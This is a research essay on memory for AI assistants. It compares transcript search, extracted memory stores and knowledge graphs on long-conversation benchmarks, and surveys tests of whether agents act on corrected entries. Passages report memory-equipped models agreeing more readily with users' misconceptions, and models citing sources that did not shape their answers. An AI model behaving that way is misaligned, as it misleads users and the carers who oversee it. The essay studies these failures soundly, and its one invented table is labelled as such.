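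The gain on contradictions amounts to about one question out of 40, and two systems share it. Comparing the best of six explicit-memory systems with the best of three alternatives also gives explicit memory more chances to come out ahead by luck. So I would put weight on the result for abstaining, with the reservation above, and very little on the other two.

The size of the answering model also matters. With Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, explicit memory did best on LongMemEval-S at every token limit. Within the same model family, this advantage shrank as the models grew and could read more of the transcript. Zhou and colleagues tested no model near the current frontier, but the trend suggests that stronger models benefit less from a condensed store.

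### Information lost and information not found

A memory system can fail to answer a question because it never stored the answer or because its search didn't find it. Zhou and colleagues distinguished these failures by simulating a perfect search. BEAM marks the conversation turns that contain the evidence for each question, so they found the memory entries built from those turns and gave those entries directly to the model. They could do this only because they had a record of which part of the conversation each entry came from.

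| Store | Score with ideal search, BEAM-100K |
|---|---|
| MemoryBank | 79.5% |
| A-Mem | 78.8% |
| Transcript, all turns | 77.7% |
| LightMem | 68.5% |
| SimpleMem | 62.1% |
| Mem0 | 59.1% |
| HyperMem | 55.0% |

MemoryBank and A-Mem lost almost nothing compared with the transcript. But their best scores with a real search were 21 to 22 points lower, and transcript search had a similar shortfall. The search often fails to find answers that these stores contain.

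Better search alone cannot fix the other four stores, which consist mainly of extracted facts. On questions about changed facts, Mem0 scored 32.5% even with an ideal search, against 72.5% for the transcript. Extraction errors probably explain much of this gap. MemoryBank avoids them by keeping the original turns next to its summaries, and A-Mem's notes also include the original text.

The ideal search also gave the model irrelevant entries from HyperMem and SimpleMem, because Zhou and colleagues could trace HyperMem's entries only to a whole session and SimpleMem's only to a stretch of 20 turns. This may account for part of the two systems' low scores. Even when given the right turns of the transcript, the model lost more than a fifth of the marks.

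### What it costs to build a memory

Transcript search costs almost nothing until somebody asks a question. The memory systems first have to process the conversation, usually with many calls to a language model. These are the average figures for one LongMemEval-S history, on a single high-end graphics processor:

| System | Calls to build | Tokens to build | Minutes to build | Tokens per question | Accuracy |
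|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript, all turns | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,800 | 78.0% |
| LightMem | 109 | 114,000 | 6 | 700 | 64.0% |
| MemoryBank | 48 | 134,000 | 8 | 3,200 | 56.2% |
| SimpleMem | 34 | 298,000 | 24 | 14,500 | 46.4% |
| Mem0 | 418 | 698,000 | 42 | 7,000 | 57.0% |
| HyperMem | 364 | 1,803,000 | 88 | 9,200 | 61.8% |
| A-Mem | 988 | 2,718,000 | 215 | 15,800 | 47.4% |

A-Mem took more than three and a half hours per history and came second to last. Only LightMem used fewer tokens per question than transcript search. It saved about 1,100 per question, so it would take roughly a hundred questions about the same history to make up for the tokens used in construction. Carla's family might well ask that many over a year, but they would get less accurate answers than with transcript search.

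Changing the model that builds the memory store can help some systems and hurt others. When Zhou and colleagues rebuilt the stores for BEAM-100K with GPT-4o mini, Mem0 rose from 42.7% to 54.2%, while A-Mem and HyperMem got worse. No system beat transcript search, which scored 56.2%. They tested Mem0's design from before April 2026, so its figures may not apply to the current product.

### The graph as an index to the transcript

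None of these six systems stores labelled triples. Hu and colleagues tested graphs more directly in *Does Memory Need Graphs?*, published in January 2026. They distinguish between keys, which a search looks through, and values, which the model then reads. A memory system can use its entries as both keys and values, or use them only as keys and give the model the original sessions.

Hu and colleagues compared two kinds of key, a flat index and a graph. The flat index has one entry per session, containing a summary, a list of facts and some keywords. The graph has a node for each person or thing, with relations between nodes and a written description of each. In the version with stronger models, GPT-4o mini built the index and GPT-4o answered the questions. LongMemEval-M is a larger version of the benchmark.

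| Benchmark | What the model read | Flat index | Graph index |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongMemEval-S | Whole sessions | 76.0% | 89.2% |
| LongMemEval-S | Stored entries only | 75.2% | 69.0% |
| LongMemEval-M | Whole sessions | 63.8% | 75.4% |
| LongMemEval-M | Stored entries only | 62.0% | 59.2% |

The graph worked better when it led the model to the original conversation than when the model had to rely on the graph alone. Suppose Carla's node reads "uses a stick" and points to Wednesday's session, where she explained that her hip had been hurting since the weekend. If somebody asks why she started using the stick, the model can find the reason by following the node to that session, but not by reading the node alone. A graph used as an index can therefore leave out details without much harm, as long as it still points to the right part of the conversation.

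The amount of text explains part of the difference. When the model read only stored entries, it received 20 of them, whether from the graph or the flat index. Twenty flat entries summarize 20 sessions, whereas 20 descriptions of people and things contain much less text. The pattern also didn't hold on HaluMem, where the graph scored 63.2% and the flat index 56.5% with the same stronger models, even though the model read only stored entries.

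More importantly, these end-to-end comparisons don't include a search of the transcript, because Hu and colleagues excluded the original text as a key. They did include it in a separate test with smaller models, which measured how much of the relevant material was among the first five sessions found:

| What the search looked through | LongMemEval-S | LongMemEval-M |
|---|---|---|
| Original sessions | 90.2% | 71.1% |
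| Flat entries | 90.5% | 70.6% |
| Original sessions and flat entries | 93.8% | 76.9% |
| Graph of plain triples | 91.2% | 66.1% |
| Graph with descriptions | 93.3% | 76.6% |

The graph with descriptions did better than either the sessions or the flat entries alone, but searching both together did just as well. Plain triples, the form closest to a classical knowledge graph, came last on the larger benchmark. Hu and colleagues suggest that triples express stable facts well and events poorly. This is consistent with the difficulty of storing Carla's lunch as a single triple, but the test did not include the diary agent's graph, which gives each event its own node.

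A system should therefore keep the transcript and link the graph to passages in it. Báez Santamaría and colleagues proposed storing the two together to preserve nuance, and Hu and colleagues' results suggest that doing so also helps the agent answer questions. However, correcting the graph leaves the old sentence in the transcript.

### Why some studies report gains from graphs

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *G-Long*, report large gains from a graph of triples. A small fine-tuned language model extracts the triples, and a second model that summarises each session supplies a weight w for how important each triple is. When the user says something, G-Long finds the nodes closest to it in meaning, collects the triples attached to them and ranks each triple by:

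score = β₁ · similarity + β₂ · w + β₃ · e^(−λΔτ)

Here Δτ is the time since the agent last used the triple, λ sets how fast old triples lose priority, and the three β values weight similarity, importance and recency. The answering model receives the highest-ranked triples and the current conversation, but not the old transcript.

On LongMemEval, G-Long's recall in the top three results was 63%, compared with 45% for LD-Agent, the best competing system. With five results, G-Long answered 62% of questions correctly and LD-Agent answered 53%. People who compared replies in 50 ordinary chats preferred G-Long to LD-Agent in 64% of cases. In 54% of cases, they preferred it to an agent that had read the whole history, but this is weak evidence because there were so few chats.

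These results are consistent with those of Zhou and colleagues. In their main LongMemEval comparison, Choi and colleagues test G-Long against LD-Agent and MemoryBank, and none of their tests on that benchmark includes a plain search of the transcript. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, MemoryBank scored almost 22 points lower than the best transcript search on LongMemEval-S, so a system can score well above MemoryBank and still score below that search.

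It is also hard to tell how much of G-Long's success comes from the graph. On a sample of 50 questions, HippoRAG, a rival graph system, had a top-three recall of 36% with its own graph and 66% with G-Long's triples. Better extraction accounts for much of that improvement. G-Long's own search reached 90% on the same sample, so the search method matters too. But when Choi and colleagues let the search follow links two steps from each starting node instead of one, recall on the full benchmark fell from 63% to 53%, because nodes such as "User" connect to nearly everything.

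Results also depend on how strong the models are. When Llama 3.1 8B both built the index and answered from whole sessions, Hu and colleagues' graph beat the flat index by less than one point on LongMemEval-S. With the stronger models, it won by 13 points. Some earlier studies also reported gains from elaborate graphs, while others found simpler designs just as good. Hu and colleagues attribute this disagreement to differences in data, models and implementation details that many papers don't fully describe. For the same reason, G-Long's 62% isn't comparable with the 78% or 89% from the other two studies.

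### Many notes or few

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) is about agents that write notes for their own later use. A detailed Chinese account, 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), describes an experiment in which Claude models played the video game *Pokémon Red* with a folder for notes. After about 10,000 steps, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files and won one badge, the game's marker of progress, while Claude Fable 5 had written nine files and won four.

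Sonnet 3.7 made a file for every battle, item and character, and its notes kept going out of date. At one point it spent 17 steps creating six files and deleting nine, without making a move in the game. Fable 5 wrote down only what the screen wouldn't show again, such as plans and tactics that had worked.

Fable 5 is a much newer and more capable model and would probably have got further with almost any notes, so the comparison doesn't show that fewer notes are better. A fair test would have the same model play with many notes and with few. There is better reason to worry about outdated notes. *Your AI Agent Remembers Everything. That's the Problem* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which facts changed partway through. After the change, an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21, compared with 0.31 for an agent with no memory.

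Another of Anthropic's experiments compared a record with its source more directly. Agents running Claude Opus 5 read about 350,000 files from a software company and built a wiki of linked pages about them. Answers to 25 questions met 48% of the marking criteria when agents used the wiki alone, 53% when they searched the files, and 61% when they did both. Using both also saved about 20,000 tokens per question. The test was small and used company documents rather than conversations, but the result agrees with Hu and colleagues' finding that a record works best alongside its source.

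The wiki helped most when an answer was spread across documents. On 24 questions about company mergers, more than half of which needed several files, agents scored 87% with a wiki and 73% with search alone. On another legal task, where a single file usually contained the answer, the wiki made no clear difference. In one case, the agents turned ten documents into a wiki 1.77 times as long as the originals. PyTorchKR's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), a Korean summary, adds that building and maintaining a wiki also takes computation, and warns against combining these experiments into a single ranking.

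An agent can also check its notes against the original log. In one *Pokémon* run, Claude noted that a building was east of a mountain when it was to the west. Because of this mistake, Claude went back to the wrong side three times and never reached the next city. Anthropic then had Claude compare the faulty notes with the session log, and Claude corrected the note and reached the city. A carer who doubts an entry about Carla could do the same if someone has kept the transcript.

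### What these scores don't measure

All of these tests measure the agent's performance, not whether people can control or understand it. A transcript search may answer 78% of questions correctly and still give the carer no entry to correct. Choi and colleagues write that explicit triples let users or administrators find and delete particular memories, which would support the legal right to be forgotten. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and none of the researchers asked anyone to correct an entry and see what the agent did next.

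Most of the systems also store summaries, short facts or linked notes, which are far from the kind of record Vossen and colleagues have in mind. Hu and colleagues' graph comes closer, but it relies on free-text descriptions and has no separate place for a speaker's certainty or denial. The benchmark conversations are between one user and one assistant, so they include no one like Nina, who could dispute where Carla had lunch. A fair test of the diary agent's graph would need questions about who made a claim, how sure they were and whether anyone disagreed.

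*Beyond Recall* (2026) points out that the answer to every LongMemEval question is a fact that somebody explicitly stated in the conversation. This also favours the transcript, because a good search can find the passage that contains the answer. A record that draws on many conversations might be more useful for patterns that nobody put into words, such as Carla's habit of playing down her difficulties, but the benchmark has no questions about these.

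A survey of 435 papers, cited by Bronsdon, found that researchers have paid more attention to storing and finding memories than to governing or discarding them. *Your AI Is Still Obeying a Rule You Forgot* (Illingworth, 2026) describes what can happen when an old instruction stays in memory. Illingworth had told his research tool to bring him only peer-reviewed work, and then forgot the instruction. For months the tool left out preprints and laboratory reports that he would have wanted, without showing an error message. He found the rule when he read the memory file.

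## Experiments on whether agents act on what they have stored

Illingworth's research tool kept following an entry that he had forgotten about. Carla's carer has the opposite worry, that she will correct an entry and the agent will carry on as before. This can happen even when the record is correct, because in most agents a language model reads the record as text. The model combines the entry with what it learned in training and everything else in its input, including old remarks and its own earlier replies, and the entry isn't guaranteed to override them. The agent's search may also miss the corrected entry, in which case the model doesn't read it at all.

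### Changing one entry

A tester can check whether an agent acts on a stored entry by changing or deleting only that entry and asking again. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) uses the same idea to define dependence: a reply depends on a fact about the user if changing that fact would change the substance of the reply, even if the reply never mentions it.

Suppose a tester writes 20 questions that Carla's stick should affect, such as "What do I need to take to the shops?", and puts them to the agent several times. The results here are invented:

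| What the tester does | What should happen | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again with the same record | Nothing changes | 1 of 20 answers changes |
| Rewords an unrelated entry | Nothing changes | 1 of 20 answers changes |
| Changes "uses a stick" to "walks unaided" | The advice to take the stick disappears | It disappears from 13 of 20 |
| Deletes the entry | The agent stops assuming that Carla has a stick | 8 of 20 still recommend it |

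The agent followed the edit 65% of the time, and random variation explains about 5 points of that. To find out what went wrong in the other seven cases, the tester looks at the text the model received. If the new entry was missing in four of them, the search failed in those four, and in the other three the model had the entry but didn't use it. The eight answers that still reflected the fact after it was deleted might come from a copy elsewhere in memory, or from a general assumption that people recovering from a fall need a walking stick.

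The tester also needs strict scoring rules. In *HEAMS* (2026), a benchmark for memory systems, a reply fails if it reveals a deleted value, even while explaining that the value was deleted.

### When the record contradicts what the model learned

Pham and Tran (2026) ran this kind of test on Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, in *Don't Pick a Winner*. Their benchmark, GRACE, gives a model the same question with four versions of the relevant part of the graph: intact, without the link to the answer, with a link to a wrong answer instead, and with both links.

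A wrong graph usually stopped the models from correctly answering questions that they could answer unaided. After reading one, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right on only 8% of these questions, and the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on 12%. Llama mostly declined to answer, however, and gave a wrong answer on 20%.

Canedo (2026), in *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, made a cruder change by replacing the whole relevant part of the graph with unrelated facts. Six models answered 125 questions, and each answer was scored from 0 to 1 by how closely its wording matched the correct answer. When the models could also use their own knowledge, the average score fell from 0.63 with the right facts to 0.23 with the unrelated ones. With the unrelated facts, they scored 0.55 on questions they could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on the rest. Questions about Carla resemble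 the second group, because a model has learned nothing about her in training.

Models don't always answer from the text they are given. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) gave five models sentences that contradicted known facts, such as the name of a film's director. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer. The first two columns cover 450 questions and the last covers 100.

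| Model | Sentence shown with the question | Shown after the model had given its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 50.6% |

Most models were less likely to change an answer once they had given it, especially about well-known facts. After giving an answer, Claude changed it for 95% of obscure facts and 72% of famous ones. If the same applies to personal facts, a carer who corrects the record mid-conversation will find it harder to get the agent to use the correction than one who starts a new conversation, because the agent's earlier advice is still in the model's input. The instruction had an even larger effect, and when Jeripity Venkata told the models to use only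 the document, all five did so every time.

Smaller details of wording also affect whether a model answers from its context or from what it has learned. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 open models with prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models tended to answer more often from what they had learned. But rephrasing the question could change how often a model did so by as much as 95 percentage points, and Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model. A tester should therefore ask about Carla's stick in several ways.

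Nor is it obvious that an agent should always follow its record. Pham and Tran award a point for a right answer, subtract one for a wrong answer and give nothing for declining. If a fixed method scores S_right on correct records and S_wrong on incorrect ones, and a proportion p of records is correct, its overall score is:

S = p · S_right + (1 − p) · S_wrong

A typical method that follows the graph scores 70 when a record is right and −64 when it is wrong. Such a method would score 63 if 95% of records were right, 16 if 60% were, and just below zero if 45% were. So the agent needs some idea of how reliable its record is, and it could reasonably trust entries the carer has confirmed more than entries a program extracted.

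Pham and Tran built a system that lets the user state this reliability. With Qwen, it scored 45 on GRACE, compared with 29 for the best existing method. But on questions about housing law, where the model knew little, it scored 2, while simply reading the supplied text scored 11. Weighing the record against learned knowledge helps only where the model has learned something relevant. The model might have learned the side effects of Carla's tablets, but not whether she uses a walking stick.

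### Old entries that still shape the answer

New entries about personal facts usually compete mainly with older entries. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark undermines an earlier one without directly contradicting it. For example, a user who cycles to work mentions months later that they have broken a leg. The agent then has to pass three tests. The first asks whether the user still cycles, the second requests a bike maintenance plan as if they did, and the third requests a plan for this week's commute.

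| System | Direct question | False assumption | Open request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, whole history | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.4, whole history | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% |
| LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% |
| Zep | 6.5% | 0.5% | 11.0% |
| CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% |

The three memory systems ran on GPT-4o mini, an old and weak model, so their scores aren't comparable with Gemini's. The gaps within each row are more informative. Gemini usually recognised that the user had stopped cycling, yet in most cases it accepted the false assumption that they still cycled. A carer who checked the agent by asking "Does Carla still walk unaided?" would therefore overestimate it.

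Chao and colleagues also found that LightMem retrieved the new remark for 68% of open requests, but 79% of the replies in those cases still failed. When a new remark came in, LightMem often found the related old entry, but it marked only 3% of these entries for updating. CUPMem, their own prototype, identifies outdated entries when it writes to memory and lets the model rely only on current ones. This greatly improved resistance to false assumptions, but CUPMem still failed most open requests.

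Sometimes the agent marks an old entry as invalid but then ignores the mark, as *StaleBench* (2026) found in the default search of Graphiti, Zep's graph engine. In other systems, the search misses the new fact. Of the 39 errors that the graph memory *SAGE* (2026) made on questions about updated facts, 36 occurred because the relevant entries were stored but were not among the ten that reached the model.

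Retrieving more text does not reliably solve the problem. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) describes 74 questions for which the model always received both the old and the new version of a fact. Increasing the supplied text from 64 to 512 tokens reduced the number of correct answers by ten.

Agents also make mistakes when a fact has been corrected but a conclusion drawn from the old version is still stored. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), agents answered 90.7% of questions correctly in that situation, and 99.6% once the outdated conclusion was removed. Accuracy was 99.1% when an unrelated statement of the same length replaced the conclusion, so it was the conclusion's content that lowered accuracy. This is the best-controlled of these experiments, and it supports the view that when someone corrects the entry about Carla's stick, the inference that she can manage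 the stairs should be removed too.

Sun and He instead check the reply after the model has drafted it. An open-ended reply can rely on an outdated fact without stating it, and even GPT-5.5 found only 38% of these hidden assumptions when it worked from the draft. Their system therefore also checks the draft against each fact that has changed. Ordinary code verifies that the quoted evidence exists and that the newer entry is in fact newer. The system scored 73.6% on *STALE*, 5 points more than its predecessor, but did not improve on a harder set of scenarios.

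The form of an entry may also determine whether editing it has any effect. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that store records of past tasks and short lessons drawn from them. Emptying the detailed records or swapping them for irrelevant ones usually made the agents perform much worse, but corrupting the lessons often made little difference. In one system that stored only lessons, deleting them reduced success, but replacing their words with meaningless symbols hardly did. These lessons were about tasks such as using websites, not facts about people, but if the same is true of personal summaries, a carer could rewrite "Carla is managing well at home" and see no change in the advice.

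### Facts that the search never connects to the question

In all these tests, the stored fact and the question are about related things. *Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where only outside knowledge connects them. For example, a user mentions a tree-nut allergy and later asks for a macaron recipe. Macarons contain almond flour, but neither text mentions almonds, so a similarity search is unlikely to retrieve the allergy.

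Their benchmark, InMind, contains 125 such tasks. Public sources such as food-safety guidance support the connection in 113 of them, and experts wrote the other 12. The researchers placed each fact in the middle of a long conversation history and followed it with 38 more sessions. They then asked for the fact directly and, separately, asked a question that depended on it. GPT-5-mini both wrote and judged the answers.

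| What the agent used | Recalled the fact when asked | Fact reached the model for the indirect question | Applied the fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact placed in the model's input | not asked | 100% | 84.0% |
| Profile that is always visible | 98.4% | not measured | 68.8% |
| Plain transcript search | 97.6% | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| MemoryOS | 96.8% | 7.2% | 14.4% |
| A-Mem | 100% | 12.0% | 9.6% |
| Mem0 | 76.8% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

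The search rows show results with the stronger of two embedding models. None of the six memory systems that Li and colleagues tested applied more than 14.4% of the facts. The model had enough knowledge to make the connection in most cases, and the agents had stored most of the facts, so the systems failed mainly at retrieval. An agent that planned its own searches and could repeat them up to 15 times did no better, at 7.2%.

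These figures don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because Li and colleagues deliberately kept tasks that were hard for similarity search. They began with 1,000 candidate tasks and discarded 700 because the fact resembled the question too closely. They also used the same model to answer the questions and judge the answers, which could inflate the scores, though hardly enough to explain a gap of almost 70 points.

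The always-visible profile was a text file of at most 200 lines. A model rewrote it after each session, and the agent read it before every answer. It did far better than any search. MemoryOS also keeps a profile in view, but that profile seldom included the relevant fact. A short profile would suit Carla's carer too, because she could read all of it. Somebody would still have to decide what to include, and a fact that seems trivial today might matter later.

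### Memories applied where they don't belong

Keeping facts in view may lead the model to use them when it shouldn't. InMind doesn't measure this because it doesn't penalize unnecessary warnings. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an agent appropriately ignores, limits, updates or uses what it retrieves.

An agent with memory may agree with the user too readily. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) tested this on generated conversations in which users express plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and morality. Across three memory systems and five families of models, memory always increased agreement with the misconceptions, by up to 40% compared with giving the model the conversation itself. The paper attributes the errors mainly to how the systems extract memories from conversations. Suppose Carla says she takes her blood-pressure tablets only when she feels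 dizzy, and the assistant explains that she should take them every day. A system that keeps snippets of what users say may store her statement without the correction.

*PersistBench* (2026) compared five models with and without the user's stored memories. On 200 questions designed to elicit agreement, removing the memories substantially reduced the failure rate, to an average of about 30%. The judge could still see the memories, so it may have counted some accidental agreement as a failure.

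An agent can also reuse an old conclusion that may no longer hold. In one example from *Understanding and Mitigating Inference-Time Overreliance Using Agentic Memory* (2026), Mem0 retrieves a solved problem about citrus fruit and scurvy, including the answer "Yes". The new problem looks almost the same, but the probabilities that determine the answer have changed, and the old "Yes" biases the model towards the wrong conclusion. The paper proposes MemTrim, which compares the two problems and removes a stored answer if its basis has changed.

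*Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) uses a test similar to the change-one-entry test while the agent is running. The method estimates whether each candidate memory improves the answer and keeps only those with a positive and stable effect. In the paper's own benchmark, this stopped the agent from adopting any of the planted false memories. It is less clear how an agent could judge whether a memory improves the answer when nobody has marked the right one, as with advice about Carla's walk.

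### Whether an explanation is true

An agent may cite an entry that is correct and supports its advice but did not influence that advice. In the invented test, eight of 20 answers still recommended the stick after the tester deleted the entry about it. If the agent had cited that entry in all 20, those eight explanations would be doubtful.

InMind contains an unintended example of this. With the weaker embedding model, plain transcript search retrieved the relevant fact for only one of the 125 questions, yet 12 answers were scored as applying it. Most of the 12 presumably contained a general warning that happened to fit. If the agent had later found the user's allergy in its record and cited it as the reason for the warning, that explanation would have looked convincing but been false.

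*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) calls this post-rationalization, meaning that a model arrives at an answer first and then looks for a source to support it. To test for it, the researchers took a statement that a model had cited, added it to another document, such as a randomly chosen one, and found that the model sometimes cited that document instead. This suggests post-rationalization but doesn't prove it, because the altered document does contain the statement and the model might have read it there.

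*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) added a control to an existing method and found that about one citation in seven was unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Three search agents trained with rewards for correct answers cited sources no more faithfully than the model they started from, and one did slightly worse, so better answers don't imply more faithful citations.

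Some measures called "faithfulness" don't test whether agents act on what they have stored. Canedo reports a faithfulness of 0.91 for models that listed the triples they had used, but the score only measures whether those triples were in the supplied graph. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that retrieval in general lets people check what a source contains but not how the model reasoned from it.

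Removing or changing the cited entry gives better evidence. If the answer stays the same without the entry, the entry was probably unnecessary. If changing "uses a stick" to "uses a walking frame" changes the advice to match, the explanation has good support. The tester should compare this with a change to an unrelated entry, because any alteration to the input can affect a model's answer. If two entries are each enough on their own, for instance because Carla and Nina both mentioned the stick, removing only one would change nothing, so the tester has to remove both. This test shows what the answer depended on, but not what happened inside the model.

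### Letting a program find the answer

The simplest way to tie an agent to its record is to instruct the model to use nothing else. *Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* (2025) describes a system that restricts the model to the triples in a graph. Such instructions can be effective. When Canedo gave models no facts and told them to answer only from the facts provided, they scored 0.035, compared with 0.30 when they could answer freely. But the model still selects the relevant triples and draws inferences from them, so its explanation still needs the same testing.

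A stricter design takes that choice away from the model. If the carer asks who said that Carla had lunch at home, a program can run the SPARQL query shown earlier and get back Carla's and Nina's names, their positions and the dates. The model only turns these results into a sentence. Correcting an entry then changes the results directly, and the query and its results accurately show where the content came from. Something still has to translate the carer's question into the right query, and the model might distort the results when wording them. A fixed sentence template would prevent that distortion, but the language would be stiffer.

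No published experiment seems to compare this design directly with a model reading the same graph. *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models* (2026) provides the closest evidence. It studies models that look up facts in an external database, and found that they could sometimes still produce a deleted fact, either by reconstructing it from a similar entry or by drawing on their own parameters. In one test with questions about sports, the parameters supplied two of 100 deleted facts. An exact query wouldn't return a merely similar entry, and a template wouldn't add anything from the parameters.

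However, a program that only looks things up can't give much advice. A query about macarons finds no allergy unless the graph also records that they contain almond flour, and the language model supplies that kind of knowledge. The model could propose queries for the program to run, but Li and colleagues point out that it would have to guess the connection before seeing the fact. For example, to warn a user about lilies, it would first have to propose a query about whether they keep a cat.

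When a question needs both sources, an agent could report what the graph contains separately from what the model adds, as Pham and Tran's system does. Carla's carer might read that Carla said on Wednesday that she uses a stick, followed by general advice about walking after a fall. The carer could correct the first part in the record and ask the physiotherapist about the second.

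## Experiments on reading and changing knowledge inside the model

When Carla's carer corrects an entry in the record, the general advice that comes with it still draws on what the model learned in training. After years of experiments, researchers can read some of what a model represents about the person it is talking to, and change it during the conversation. They have found it much harder to rewrite or remove a fact in the parameters cleanly. The case for explicit records is therefore partly wrong to assume that nobody can look up or change what a model learned in training because the model holds it implicitly.

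### How a network holds a fact and a conversation

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called an activation vector, and each layer adds to those numbers. The layer computes what to add by multiplying the vector by large tables of parameters. The vector for "Utrecht" at first represents only the word, but some layers later it also carries the information that Utrecht is a Dutch city. This fact is spread across many parameters, which also contribute to facts about Delft and Amersfoort.

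Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran the founding experiment on where models store such facts, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They gave a model the start of a sentence about a well-known subject, such as the Space Needle in Seattle, and added noise to the subject's vectors so that the model could no longer finish the sentence correctly. Then they restored the original vectors one at a time. Restoring certain vectors in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject, often brought back the right answer. Single facts therefore seem to be more concentrated than "spread over the network" suggests. However, Liu and colleagues cite research in which facts are located in specific neurons, but reasoning patterns are distributed in ways that make them hard to inspect. An engineer might therefore find "Utrecht is a Dutch city" more easily than the tendency to urge caution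 on older people.

A conversation leaves its traces in the activation vectors. Many properties correspond roughly to a direction in the space of these vectors, and a simple way to find one is to compare averages. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, did this for traits such as empathy:

v = average vector with the trait − average vector with its opposite

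s = (a · v) / ‖v‖²

Here a is the vector just before the model replies, and s is its score for the trait. If vectors had only two numbers, with v = (2, 0) and a = (1, 3), the score would be 2/4 = 0.5. The 3 doesn't affect the score because it is at right angles to v. A linear probe, another common tool, is a small classifier that learns a suitable direction from labelled examples.

### The dashboard study

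*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu, DePodesta et al., 2024) used probes to let people inspect and control a chatbot without any stored record. The researchers looked inside an open chatbot, Llama 2 13B, for its "user model", its internal representation of the person it is talking to. They trained probes on conversations in which language models played users of known backgrounds. The probes covered four attributes: age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

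The dashboard sits beside the chat and shows the probes' current estimates. According to Berkman Klein Center's *black box* (2025), the sliders move on their own as the conversation goes on. "Hi, how are you?" may shift the estimated age from child to adolescent or adult, and a mention of a transistor radio may shift it to older adult. The user can also set an attribute by hand. The system then uses a second set of probes, trained for steering, to push the model's activations in the corresponding direction while the model writes its reply.

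Nineteen people tried the chatbot with no dashboard, with a dashboard they could only read, and with one they could also adjust. They appreciated seeing the internal state, and it helped them expose biased behaviour, since they could change their apparent social class and watch the advice change. They also felt more in control. However, the group was small and the benefits were largely self-reported. Feeling in control is weaker evidence than a measured change in whether people got what they wanted.

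Carla never told the assistant that she was poor, but it may have treated her as poor because of how she writes. The dashboard would show this, though no record of her remarks contains it. But categories such as "older adult" and "lower class" are very coarse, and the designers chose the attributes in advance, so the dashboard has no slider for a specific fact such as whether she has needed a walking stick since the weekend.

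### What followed the dashboard

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a decoder to avoid relying on a fixed list of attributes. The decoder is a copy of the model that takes activations as input and answers questions about them, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" It was trained on about 70 attributes and could often answer questions about others.

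They also changed what counts as a correct reading. A probe trained on people's real gender learns to predict that, but the model's replies depend on the gender it assigns to the user, which may be wrong. So they inferred the model's "revealed belief" from its behaviour, for example by asking it for a realistic Wikipedia summary box about the user and checking which gender it filled in.

On real conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder matched users' actual gender in 61% of cases, compared with 56% for asking the model directly. It matched the model's own belief about the user's gender, as revealed by its responses to other requests, in 73%. With the larger Llama 3.1 70B, the decoder matched actual gender in 47% of cases and direct questions in 26% or 6%, depending on the format. Guessing male or female at random would do about as well as the decoder did here, so the gap mostly shows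 how poorly direct questions worked. Real conversations are also hard to use for such tests. The researchers found only two requests that revealed the smaller model's belief about gender without biasing it, and none that worked for other attributes or the larger model.

To steer the model, Choi and colleagues adjusted its activations step by step until the decoder gave the desired answer, then let the model reply from the adjusted state. A decoder that read from a single middle layer was good at reading but poor at steering. Its own answer switched to the new value, but the model's behaviour changed much less. Only a decoder connected to all the layers steered the model well. A dashboard built on the single-layer decoder would mislead a carer, because she could move the slider, see the new value on the screen and get much the same advice as before.

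Other checks support the decoder that reads all layers. The researchers separately identified small groups of neurons that influenced the model's guess about a user's country, with 14 neurons for France and 8 for South Korea. When they increased the activation of these neurons, the model's guess and the decoder's reading changed together, although the decoder had not been trained on such interventions.

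The model's internal picture of the user is also short-lived. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* studied how a 3-billion-parameter Llama model estimates its user's age. When the user changed, the estimate switched at once if the conversation mentioned the change, and otherwise usually within about one turn. If Carla handed her tablet to her daughter Nina, the picture would soon be of Nina and would contain no trace of Carla.

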